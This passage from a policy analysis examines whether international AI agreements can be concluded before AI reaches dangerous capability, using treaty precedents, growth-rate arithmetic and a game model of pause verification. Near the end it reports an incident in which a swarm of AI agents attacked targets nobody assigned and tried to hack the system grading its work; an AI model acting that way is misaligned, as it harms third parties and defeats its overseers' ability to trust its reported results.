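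The longer the wait, the more the estimate of AI growth depends on the doubling time. For the Partial Test Ban Treaty the choice hardly matters. For the CWC, the fastest and slowest rates in the table give growth estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand, and METR's figures for the time horizon alone give estimates almost as far apart. In January METR (2026) published three doubling times, depending on where the trend line starts: 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over the CWC's wait, these give growth of about 250, 4,000 and 200,000 times. The number of doublings varies less, at 8, 12 and 18, so it is the safer figure to quote.

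### The Working Group's four years

The table lists the actual dates of the BWC Working Group's sessions and of some of the main AI models released between them. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two days after the start of the conference that created the group. The session dates come mainly from the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP, 2023) and CBW Events (2026).

| Working Group | Total days on substance | Models since the previous row | Longest time horizon among them |
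|---|---|---|---|
| Conference creates the group (Nov–Dec 2022) | 0 | ChatGPT | About 30 seconds |
| Session 1, organisation only (Mar 2023) | 0 | GPT-4, Claude 1 | 4 minutes |
| Session 2 (Aug 2023) | 10 | Claude 2 | – |
| Session 3 (Dec 2023) | 15 | Gemini 1 | – |
| Session 4 (Aug 2024) | 20 | Claude 3, GPT-4o | 6 minutes |
| Session 5 (Dec 2024) | 30 | o1, Gemini 2 | – |
| Session 6 (Aug 2025) | 40 | Claude 4, GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
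| Session 7 (Dec 2025) | 45 | Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Session 8 (Feb 2026) | 50 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| Session 9 (Aug 2026) | 55 | Claude 5 | – |
| Session 10 (Dec 2026) | 60 if it runs as planned | GPT-6, Gemini 4 | Up to 27 hours |

The first time horizon comes from AI Directory, and those for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January figures. The Opus 4.6 figure, which has a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours, comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The last is METR's November figure for the best public models, measured on a new set of tasks. A dash means none of these sources gives a figure.

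From ChatGPT to the models of November 2026, the time horizon grew about 3,200-fold, which is 11.7 doublings in four years, or one every 4.1 months. These figures are rough because the tasks changed. Today's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months is a poor guide even to those four years, since it would have produced about 10,000-fold growth, three times the actual figure.

The table shows that the diplomats have been slow. No AI release made their draft's wording obsolete, though, because the draft does not regulate AI models. The BWC already bans a weapon made from a pathogen that AI helped to design. The dispute over exports, one of the main causes of the delay, is older than any of these models.

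Between the fifth and sixth sessions, Anthropic and OpenAI both took their precautions against models that might help with biological weapons. If those precautions were justified, the danger may have risen more in those eight months than in the previous two years. This interval matters more than the number of releases, because counting model generations would not have shown anything unusual about it.

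The process will continue after December 2026. Under the mandate reprinted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), an agreed report goes to the next review conference, or to an earlier special conference, "to decide on any further action". If the parties acted on it at the end of 2027, AI would have gone through another 3.3 doublings at METR's current rate.

### Will the agreement arrive before the threshold?

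A treaty is timely if it arrives before AI reaches the dangerous threshold it is meant to prevent, which may be many model generations away or only one. Judging whether it will arrive in time requires two sets of probabilities, one for when the treaty will be agreed and one for when AI will reach that threshold.

For the treaty, Guest's forecast supplies most of what is needed. It gives serious talks between the United States and China a middle estimate of four years, with a 90 percent chance of between two and eight. Guest pictured these probabilities as roughly lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. Talks are then as likely to take less than half the middle estimate as more than double it. The chance that they end within t years is

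P(t) = Φ(ln(t/4) / 0.42)

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. The spread of 0.42 puts 5 percent of cases below two years and 5 percent above eight. About 25 percent of such talks would end within three years and 70 percent within five.

Guest gave such talks a 40 percent chance of happening, so each figure has to be multiplied by 0.4. That gives a 10 percent chance of a signed agreement within three years and a 28 percent chance within five.

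After an agreement is signed, it must still enter into force, and inspectors must be able to check compliance. Guest estimated a 70 percent chance that, within six months of signature, the agreement would be in force or governments would mostly be following it informally. But Guest had not looked at how long verification took to set up in past cases. A one-year delay seems reasonable if governments prepare inspections during the negotiations and rely at first on existing tools. Three years is more realistic if the treaty must wait for a slow ratification or new monitoring devices.

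In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their date can serve as an early deadline, Patel's 2030 as a middle one, and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert median of 2050 as a late one. The three forecasts concern different milestones, so these deadlines are only examples.

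The next table counts from the end of 2026 and treats each deadline as the end of the year named.

| Threshold | Years available | Signed in time | Working in time, with a 1-year delay | Working in time, with a 3-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | Under 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2030 | 4 | 20% | 10% | Under 0.1% |
| 2050 | 24 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Even these low figures rest on optimistic assumptions. Guest counts from a risk awareness moment, and the table assumes that it has just occurred in both countries. If it occurred two years later, the chance of a signature before the end of 2030 would fall from 20 percent to 2 percent. The 40 percent may also be too high, and halving it would halve every figure.

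The speed of the talks matters only for some deadlines. With a 2050 threshold, even slow talks have ample time, so almost all the risk is that governments never start serious ones. With a 2027 threshold, talks twice as fast would still have only a 2 percent chance of producing a signature in time, and no chance of producing a working treaty if that takes another year. Speed can matter a great deal for thresholds in between. With a 2030 threshold and the same one-year delay after signature, halving the length of the talks raises the chance of success from 10 percent to 33 percent, while doubling the chance that talks begin raises it only to 20 percent.

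A government unsure which deadline to believe should average the chances, not the dates. If it gives the three dates equal weight and expects a one-year delay, the chances of 0, 10 and 40 percent average 17 percent. Averaging the dates first would give a 2036 deadline and a 39 percent chance, which hides the possibility that the threshold comes early.

### Ways the sum goes wrong

#### The wrong endpoints

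The choice of start and end dates for the BWC matters even more when the time between them is converted into doublings. The UN voted on the text eight and a half months after the Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty, which is 2.4 doublings at METR's current rate, or growth of about five times. The deadline for destroying stocks came more than seven years after the first British working paper, which is almost 25 doublings, or growth of about 26 million times. A fair comparison measures the treaty and AI progress from the same date. Counting the years governments have already spent discussing AI as part of the treaty's time, but measuring AI's progress only from today, makes the treaty look later than it is.

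#### A measure that isn't danger

METR's time horizon can double without a model getting any better at helping someone in a laboratory. Fithian found that doublings are also not equal steps in difficulty.

Some measurement errors matter less than they seem to, because an error in the horizon's level only shifts the trend in time. When METR revised its tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model had not changed. The difference equals about ten weeks of progress at the current rate. Naam found a 33-fold gap between METR's chart and OpenAI's internal work, which is five doublings. If the internal horizon grew as fast as METR's, it would be about 18 months behind. Naam's argument that it grows much more slowly matters more, because the gap would then keep widening.

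#### Trends that bend

Forecasters who extrapolate AI progress have missed in both directions. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress published in 2025, shares several authors with *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure later raised to 75 percent. Cotra seemed to make the opposite mistake. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, but by March called the software forecasts much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original guess, although the new tasks make the comparison inexact.

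Deadlines based on such trends can shift by more time than has passed between forecasts. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier again in November, largely because of METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR notes that much of the evidence it had to withhold has several plausible interpretations, so the 2027 deadline is uncertain.

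The formula assumes that the doubling time stays constant, and small, repeated changes in it compound. Ten doublings at 3.6 months take three years. If each took 10 percent less time than the one before, all ten would take just under two years, and if each took 10 percent more, almost five. Either is conceivable. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. But *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January revision, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once a training method behind the recent gains took up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets. METR's figures showed no such slowdown by November 2026.

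#### Two clocks that affect each other

The length of the talks and the date of the threshold are related, although the table of chances treats them as independent. Rapid AI progress could frighten governments into negotiating faster, as Chernobyl led them to do on nuclear accidents. If the threshold is 2030 and fear halves the length of the talks, the chance of a working treaty in time is 33 percent, as already calculated. Rapid progress could also convince the leading country that it is about to win something too valuable to give up. If that halved the chance of serious talks, the chance of a working treaty in time would fall to 5 percent.

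Negotiations can also change the pace of AI. If the governments agreed at the outset on a temporary limit that halved it, a threshold due at the end of 2030 would move to the end of 2034, and the chance of a working treaty in time would rise from 10 percent to 36 percent. But if developers hurried to finish their largest projects before a treaty could stop them, and reached the threshold a year early, the chance would fall to 2 percent. States have behaved in both ways. During the CTBT talks, Russia and the United States refrained from testing, but France and China each ran a last series of tests and then signed the treaty.

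## Choosing an instrument and rules when time is short

A ratified treaty is usually the slowest way for governments to restrain AI. The table shows how long four alternatives took. The start dates are approximate because officials had usually begun work before anything became public.

| Instrument | First step to effect | Months | Whom it binds | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council Resolution 1540 | US call (Sept 2003) to adoption (Apr 2004) | 7 | All UN members | The Council, if no permanent member objects |
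| Iran nuclear deal | Interim accord (Nov 2013) to full limits (Jan 2016) | 26 | Seven states and the EU, politically | Any of them |
| Bletchley Declaration on AI | Summit announced (June 2023) to declaration (Nov 2023) | 5 | Nobody | Any government, by ignoring it |
| US export-control order on two AI models | Order (12 June 2026) | Under 1 | One company | The US government |

### Quicker forms and their price

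#### A Security Council resolution

UN members have agreed in advance to carry out the Security Council's decisions on threats to peace, so the Council can bind every state on the day it votes, with no signatures or ratifications.

In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked the UN Security Council to act against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to terrorists. Scoop's *UNSC Resolution 1540* (2004), an American account, explains that the United States did not think it had time for months or years of negotiation. The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004. According to the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD*, the United States took almost three months to write a draft, another three to win over the other four permanent members, and one month to win over the remaining ten members.

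The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* orders all states to outlaw nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in private hands and to control the materials for making them. These duties have no end date. Repealing them would take another resolution, which any permanent member could veto, so this is the hardest of the four instruments to undo.

Part of the tradeoff was vague wording. States must adopt "appropriate effective" laws, but each decides for itself what that means. China had the word "interdiction" removed. Pakistan, whose leading nuclear scientist had just been exposed as a smuggler, got a clarification that the resolution applied only to the future. Pakistan's ambassador also said his country would not accept inspections of its nuclear sites.

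The fifteen governments on the Security Council had also made law for all other states. *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, 2004) counts this as only the second time since 1945 that the Council had laid down such sweeping general rules. It first did so in a resolution on terrorism, seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. India complained that the Council would both write the rules and monitor compliance. Some speakers wanted a treaty instead, though states also recognised that negotiating one could take years.

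A duty that is binding immediately can still take decades to carry out. The UN Security Council gave its monitoring committee a two-year mandate in 2004 and has since extended it to November 2032, according to the United Nations.

A resolution similar to Resolution 1540 could require every state to make AI developers guard the weights of models that could help someone build a weapon. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst point out that 1540's definition of a "non-state actor" is wide enough to include ordinary companies. The United States and China would both have to let the new resolution pass, and they might, since neither wants terrorists to have such a model. This approach would work less well for limits on the two countries' own AI projects, because either could veto any attempt to enforce them.

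#### A political agreement

A political agreement is not legally binding, so it needs no ratification. In 2015, for example, Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Opinio Juris' *State Department Confirms that Senators Rubio and Cotton were Right* (2015) reports that the State Department told Congress that the deal was not a treaty and that nobody had signed it.

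Negotiators adopted an interim accord on Iran's nuclear program in November 2013, and it applied from 2014 while they worked on the full agreement, which they finished on 14 July 2015. The Security Council endorsed the full agreement six days later. Its main limits and sanctions relief began on 16 January 2016, after inspectors had certified Iran's first steps, according to the Congressional Research Service (2016). The interim accord is the part most worth copying for AI. A simple limit on the largest training runs could take effect within months and stay in force while diplomats negotiated inspections.

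The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, after a change of president. *Elements of Its Own Demise* (2019) argues that the Obama administration contributed to this by not seeking Congress's approval and settling for a political commitment. But a treaty would have needed 67 votes in the Senate, which it had little chance of getting. A treaty also doesn't guarantee that a country stays. The Senate approved the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, but President Bush withdrew from it in 2002 after giving six months' notice.

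Congress can also slow political agreements. A 2015 law makes the president submit any nuclear agreement with Iran to Congress, binding or not, and wait 30 days before lifting sanctions that Congress has imposed. The law still applied in June 2026, when the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum to end a war. Under the memorandum, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without ending them permanently, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The White House sent the text to Congress on 18 June. Four days later the Treasury paused sanctions on Iranian oil, a step that appears inconsistent with the 30-day wait, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Congress could pass a similar law for AI agreements.

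One provision of the 2015 deal survived the American withdrawal. Restoring UN sanctions would normally require a Security Council vote, which Russia or China could veto. The negotiators instead agreed that sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. France, Germany and Britain made such a complaint in August 2025. A resolution to continue the relief won only four votes, according to the United Nations' *10,001st Meeting*, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. The rule for what would happen if governments disagreed therefore mattered more than the deal's legal status.

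#### A summit declaration

Britain announced an AI safety summit in June 2023 and held it at Bletchley Park that November. On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, issued a declaration that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

The countries could agree so quickly because the declaration required nothing specific of them. Its main product was shared research. Thirty-three countries contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which Britain had commissioned (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). Political support proved easy to lose. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement of the Paris summit in February 2025.

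#### A national order

Export controls are national rules on what companies may supply to foreigners. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned nineteen days later, on 1 July. The article treats this and other interventions that summer as a licensing system in practice, although the president's order on AI disclaimed any licensing requirement.

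No treaty process comes close to this speed. The department did not need another government's consent, but that also meant no other government had a say in when the restriction ended. The order also did not restrain Chinese developers, whose models are only months behind. A country that restrains its own companies this way for long will worry about losing its lead.

#### Combining them

Governments can combine instruments. If the danger is that a company will publish the weights of a hazardous model, the United States and China could each order their own companies not to do so and promise each other to keep the orders in place. They could then ask the Security Council to make the rule binding on everyone else. The Council endorsed the Iran deal in six days because all five permanent members had helped negotiate it.

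This sequence would work less well for inspections inside private data centres, which would still need new laws in many countries.

### Why a ban by purpose lasts

A quickly made agreement is of little use if its rules soon go out of date. The BWC's negotiators avoided this with the general-purpose criterion, which bans biological agents according to their intended purpose instead of listing them. The treaty opened for signature in 1972, a year before scientists reported the first genetically engineered bacteria, but it covered engineered weapons without amendment.

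The CWC likewise bans every toxic chemical unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has an amount that fits that purpose. The ban extends beyond the chemicals on the treaty's three lists, which mainly set what companies must declare and what inspectors check.

In March 2018, attackers poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. Novichok agents were not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, but using one as a weapon was already illegal because the convention's ban depends on a chemical's purpose. In November 2019, the parties agreed to add Novichok agents to the lists, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

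The drawback is that inspectors can't see a purpose, and the BWC's wording did nothing to reveal the secret Soviet programme.

A rule against hostile purposes would also cover only some of the dangers from AI. It would cover a person who uses a model to design a pathogen, but not a company that tries to build a useful product and makes a system it cannot control. A rule for the second case would have to describe an outcome, for example by banning the training of any system that its developer cannot show to be controllable.

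An outcome rule would not go out of date as models improved, but nobody yet knows how to apply one reliably. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal to make developers prove their systems safe, and report that its proponents concede that full proof is impossible in practice. Tests for dangerous abilities help only partly, because a high score does not show that a model is dangerous in practice. Whoever enforced the rule would therefore have to rely heavily on judgment, and rival governments may not trust each other's judgment.

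### Why lists and numbers go out of date

Lists and numerical limits are easier to check. Resolution 1540's controls on materials, for example, cover items that treaties or national lists already name. But someone has to keep those lists current, and governments outside the groups that write them may object. Pakistan refused to be bound automatically by lists drawn up by closed groups of exporting countries.

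AI rules usually set thresholds by training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. President Joe Biden's 2023 order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed have starting thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The highest is ten thousand times the lowest, so countries would have to negotiate even the starting threshold.

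Any fixed computing threshold can become outdated in two opposite ways. A threshold for reporting gradually covers too many models, because the largest training runs grow about fivefold each year and a size that was exceptional when legislators chose the number soon becomes routine. A cap meant to keep a dangerous ability out of reach gradually covers too few, because better methods produce the same ability with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, the cap would have to fall to an eighth of its original level after three years to keep working.

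Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that a cap on computing would not pause AI progress even if it were below what developers commonly use, since better data and algorithms would still improve their models. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only the initial training or to include later training and the computing that a finished model uses to work through a problem. Under the narrower definition, a developer could comply and still make a model much more capable.

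One option is to revise the threshold often. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed one proposal for the parties to meet at least once a year to reconsider it, and another to revise it as often as every couple of months. The EU's law lets officials update its threshold. An international agreement could do the same only if its parties accepted changes without ratifying each one.

### Changing a limit without ratifying it again

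The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows how states can agree to this. Article 2 lets the parties "adjust" the limits on any chemical that the protocol already controls. The steps are:

1. A party proposes a change, and the secretariat sends it to all the others at least six months before they meet.
2. The parties consider it in the light of scientific assessments, which expert panels update at least every four years.
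3. They try to reach consensus. If that fails, they can decide by a two-thirds vote, which must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The change binds every party six months after the treaty's custodian notifies them, including any that voted against it.

Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. At a meeting in London in June 1990, the parties agreed on both an amendment and an adjustment, which needs no ratification. The adjustment replaced a planned 50 percent cut in the main ozone-damaging chemicals with a complete phase-out by 2000, and it took effect in March 1991. The amendment added other chemicals and took effect in August 1992. Ratification therefore added about seventeen months, even for a popular treaty. In 1992 the parties used another adjustment to bring the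 phase-out in richer countries forward to 1996.

States accepted this procedure because it is narrow. They knew which chemicals it covered and that, under the required majorities, neither rich nor poor countries could outvote the other group. The parties have made every adjustment so far by consensus, but the possibility of a vote presumably makes it harder for one government to hold out.

The parties to an AI treaty could likewise agree that they can change the number in a training limit at a meeting but cannot add a new kind of limit there. The United States and China would probably each insist on the power to block any change, but the parties would not also have to wait for the Senate and dozens of other legislatures to approve it.

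Five-yearly review conferences are far too slow for this. On the current trend, the largest training runs would grow about 3,000-fold between two conferences. Under the Montreal Protocol's timetable, a change takes about a year from proposal to effect, and training runs would grow fivefold in that time. That is still slow for AI, so negotiators would do better to shorten both of the six-month periods that make up that year, or to include a cap that falls by a fixed percentage each year unless the parties vote to stop it. The second option requires a reasonable guess about how quickly methods will improve, but the parties could correct a bad guess later.

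### A pause that gets harder to police

Revising the limit does not solve another problem, which the economist Li Gan models mathematically in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their most advanced AI for 36 months. Both keep doing safety research and acquiring chips.

The gap between the leader and the follower stays the same during the pause, but the stock of chips keeps growing. If the follower secretly restarts late in the pause, it has far more computing power than it had at the beginning. It therefore catches up with the paused leader sooner, and the leader has less time to find out and respond.

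#### How the response time shrinks

In the model the follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it copies ideas from the leader, which closes a fixed share of the gap each month. If its own research runs at a constant speed, the time it needs to catch a leader that has stopped is

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Here G is the gap in ability, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. Copying slows as the gap narrows, because less is left to copy. A follower six months behind can therefore need twelve months to catch up. With those figures, δ is about 13 percent a month. If more chips double the speed of the follower's own research, the catch-up time falls to about eight months, even though the starting gap is still six months.

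In Gan's full model, research also speeds up as AI improves. The model assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and that four times the computing power only doubles the speed of research. The catch-up time is then 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two years.

#### When monitoring costs too much

Gan then asks whether both countries would still choose to keep the agreement. Each outcome has an invented value, the same for both countries. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5, a successful secret advance 3.2 and an open race 1.0. If one country cheats and the other catches it in time, the result is an open race.

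Under these values, a country gains 1.5 by cooperating and 2.2 by cheating successfully, both compared with racing. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of getting away with it falls to 1.5/2.2, or 68 percent, so inspectors need only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time. As the response time shrinks, they have to look harder to keep that chance, and the cost rises. In the base case, the response time drops below 6.9 months when the pause is 18.9 months old, and from then on monitoring would cost each country more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement.

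The table shows how the date moves when Gan changes one condition at a time.

| Condition | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| Base case | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | At least 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
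| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Equal safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, and so more valuable to both sides. The figure of 31.8 months comes from cheaper monitoring without the extra safety research. The model stops applying at that point because, from then on, the pause would end before a cheating side could catch up. The calculation therefore does not show that cooperation fails.

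#### How far to trust the dates

Gan offers these dates as a scenario, not as forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Nobody has measured what the United States or China would gain from a pause. Gan's base case also uses lower odds of catastrophe than the scenario behind the rest of the model. With that scenario's odds, cooperation can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a renewed race would be so dangerous that the leader would not carry out its threat to restart. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is much lower, at 25 percent, the countries gain so little from the pause that cooperation lasts only until month 0.1.

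Some of Gan's assumptions favour an agreement. Gan counts the money and effort inspections require but leaves out the secrets they might reveal, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main reason arms control is rare. A 32 percent chance of detection may remove the incentive to cheat, but a government that fears for its survival would surely want more. Under Gan's figures, a 90 percent chance would require about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for, even on the first day.

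Other assumptions work against an agreement. Gan treats the follower overtaking the paused leader as decisive, but in the same model a leader that paused for the full 36 months would still be first to build AI that beats top human experts. Gan also assumes that computing power grows faster than the nine-month doubling Epoch AI reports for new AI chips.

The direction of the result is more believable than the dates. A follower with more chips can catch up faster, so inspectors need to detect cheating faster in the third year of a pause than in the first. Negotiators could set a detection deadline that gets shorter each year. They could also limit how many new chips each side installs, so that the response time would shrink more slowly.

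### Deciding when the limits end

Even a pause that both sides keep has to end somehow, and arms control offers few precedents for planning that end. Finke studied how eight earlier agreements, including the BWC, the NPT and the Paris Agreement on climate change, handle their own ending. None of them includes conditions for judging that the whole agreement has achieved its purpose. Most of their rules on ending cover a state that wants to leave early.

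Finke recommends that a cap on training compute last five years, assuming the NATO countries and China have signed. During that time, a new organisation would work out conditions for relaxing the cap, which would have to deal with AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the cap by two years or end it.

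The plan reverses the order that states followed on the ozone layer. In 1985 they agreed to do research, and binding cuts followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for that, so the limit would come first and the conditions later. This also makes the initial talks easier, since governments would not have to agree in advance on what counts as safe AI. A fixed term may shorten the talks too, though New START shows that a fixed-term treaty can expire with nothing to replace it.

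Finke would also let a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. That is short by the standards of arms control, although the BWC requires only three. The clause is meant for cases where a country outside the agreement is about to catch up. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so the parties would have roughly that long to react. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would leave the clause out. A notice period only helps with governments that leave openly, so the agreement would still need monitoring to detect those that cheat.

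A fixed end date has its own risk, because companies that expect the cap to lapse can spend the five years preparing to race. If computing power kept doubling every six months, as Gan assumes, they would have about a thousand times as much at the end as at the beginning. Finke suggests raising the cap in steps, which would at least spread out the increase.

The plan is weakest when the parties disagree, because a government that wants the cap gone can let it lapse by refusing an extension. The negotiators of the Iran deal faced the same problem and made the restrictions return unless governments voted otherwise. An AI agreement could keep its cap in force until the parties voted to relax it, and a government that could not accept this could use the four-month exit. Some governments would hesitate to sign on those terms, and persuading them could use up some of the time that a fixed term saves.

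## Whether the speed objection is decisive

The speed objection rests on four premises:

1. An AI treaty would take years to bind anyone.
2. AI will become dangerous sooner than that.
3. A treaty that arrives after the danger is useless or harmful.
4. Something quicker would do more good.

The speed objection rules out a treaty only if all four premises hold. If nothing quicker works better, for example, even a slow treaty may be worth having. The premises can also hold for one kind of treaty and fail for another.

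### The argument at its strongest

The policy writer Anton Leicht makes the speed objection in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, under the heading "AI Moves Fast, Treaties Don't". He worries less about new models making a treaty's wording outdated than about governments changing their minds while they negotiate. Talks might start with deepfakes, copyright or jobs and end with misuse and military advantage. Governments would reopen earlier compromises each time they noticed a new aspect of AI.

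Leicht's example is the European Union's AI Act, which officials began as technical regulation of a consumer market. When AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government took over. They saw little reason to trust bargains that their advisers had struck with other priorities in mind, and the law almost failed.

Slow talks can also do harm by giving governments a reason to put off other measures. Britain may be an example. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), it wants international agreement on AI safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. A treaty may also lock in rules that suited AI when the talks began, much as the CTBT's list of 44 states still reflects reactor tables from the mid-1990s. If these harms are large, a failed attempt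 at a treaty is worse than no attempt.

### Duration depends on what governments want

In the cases compared earlier, talks went quickly once every state able to block an agreement wanted it, or once the other states went ahead without the objectors. Treaties therefore took years partly because some governments did not yet want them. Someone who holds the speed objection can answer that the main AI powers don't want a treaty either. That may be true, but the objection is then about a lack of political will, which faster diplomacy would not fix.

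Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious. Leicht also expects agreements to come out of crises, at hurried summits where heads of government make the decisions themselves. The trigger could be a cyberattack, an engineered pathogen, a dangerous system in the hands of a rogue group, or an arms race that has become too expensive for the countries leading it. Leicht attributes the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the last of these. The expensive naval race went on for years after the First World War and stopped only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships.

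Relying on a shock is risky, as the weak response to Fukushima showed. The first serious AI accident might also be the one a treaty was supposed to prevent. And leaders in a hurry can agree on bad terms. Leicht points to the Treaty of Versailles, whose negotiators sidelined their experts and imposed terms on Germany that helped destabilise Europe for decades.

Leicht suggests writing short, self-contained proposals now, so that leaders in a crisis can adopt some of them without accepting a whole package. This answers part of the speed objection well, because much of the work would be done before a crisis. The Chernobyl conventions took five months largely for this reason. But proposals narrow enough for a crisis meeting would probably cover incident reports or the security of model weights. Inspecting private data centres would still require detailed rules and, in many countries, new laws.

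#### Could AI speed up the diplomats?

Guest hoped that language models would help negotiators find compromises, and the AI Frontiers commentary suggested that AI could search company records for inspectors. There is little evidence yet that either use of AI would shorten a real arms control process.

Faster drafting would have saved little time on the BWC, which the superpowers wrote in four months once they agreed on its scope. AI could help more with a treaty like the CWC, which has long, detailed inspection rules, by looking for contradictions in the draft or ways to cheat under a proposed rule. Delegations would have to trust the model, though, and a Chinese delegation probably would not rely on an American model to find the loopholes in an American draft. The same tools would also help anyone trying to hide a training run from inspectors.

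### Companies can change the pace of AI

Most forecasts that make a treaty look late assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the system grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

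*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), published by Axios, reports that the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* names OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, among those who agreed. It also reports that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI.

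Acting on the agreement has proved harder, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) predicted within days. Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would admit outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second were legally difficult without government support, and promised the third only "to the extent this is possible".

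In the follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI improving itself. But he rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic also put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

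Critics doubt that companies should set the pace of AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed Amodei's admission that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that the companies design may favour whichever one is ahead.

#### How much time a slowdown could buy

If model generations would otherwise come a year apart and a 90-day wait added 90 days to each gap, the fourth generation would arrive a year late. In the earlier calculation, which put the danger threshold at the end of 2030, an extra year raises the chance of having a working treaty in time from 10 to 20 percent. Anthropic's 14-day wait would add only eight weeks over four generations, and less if staff used the time for work they had to do anyway.

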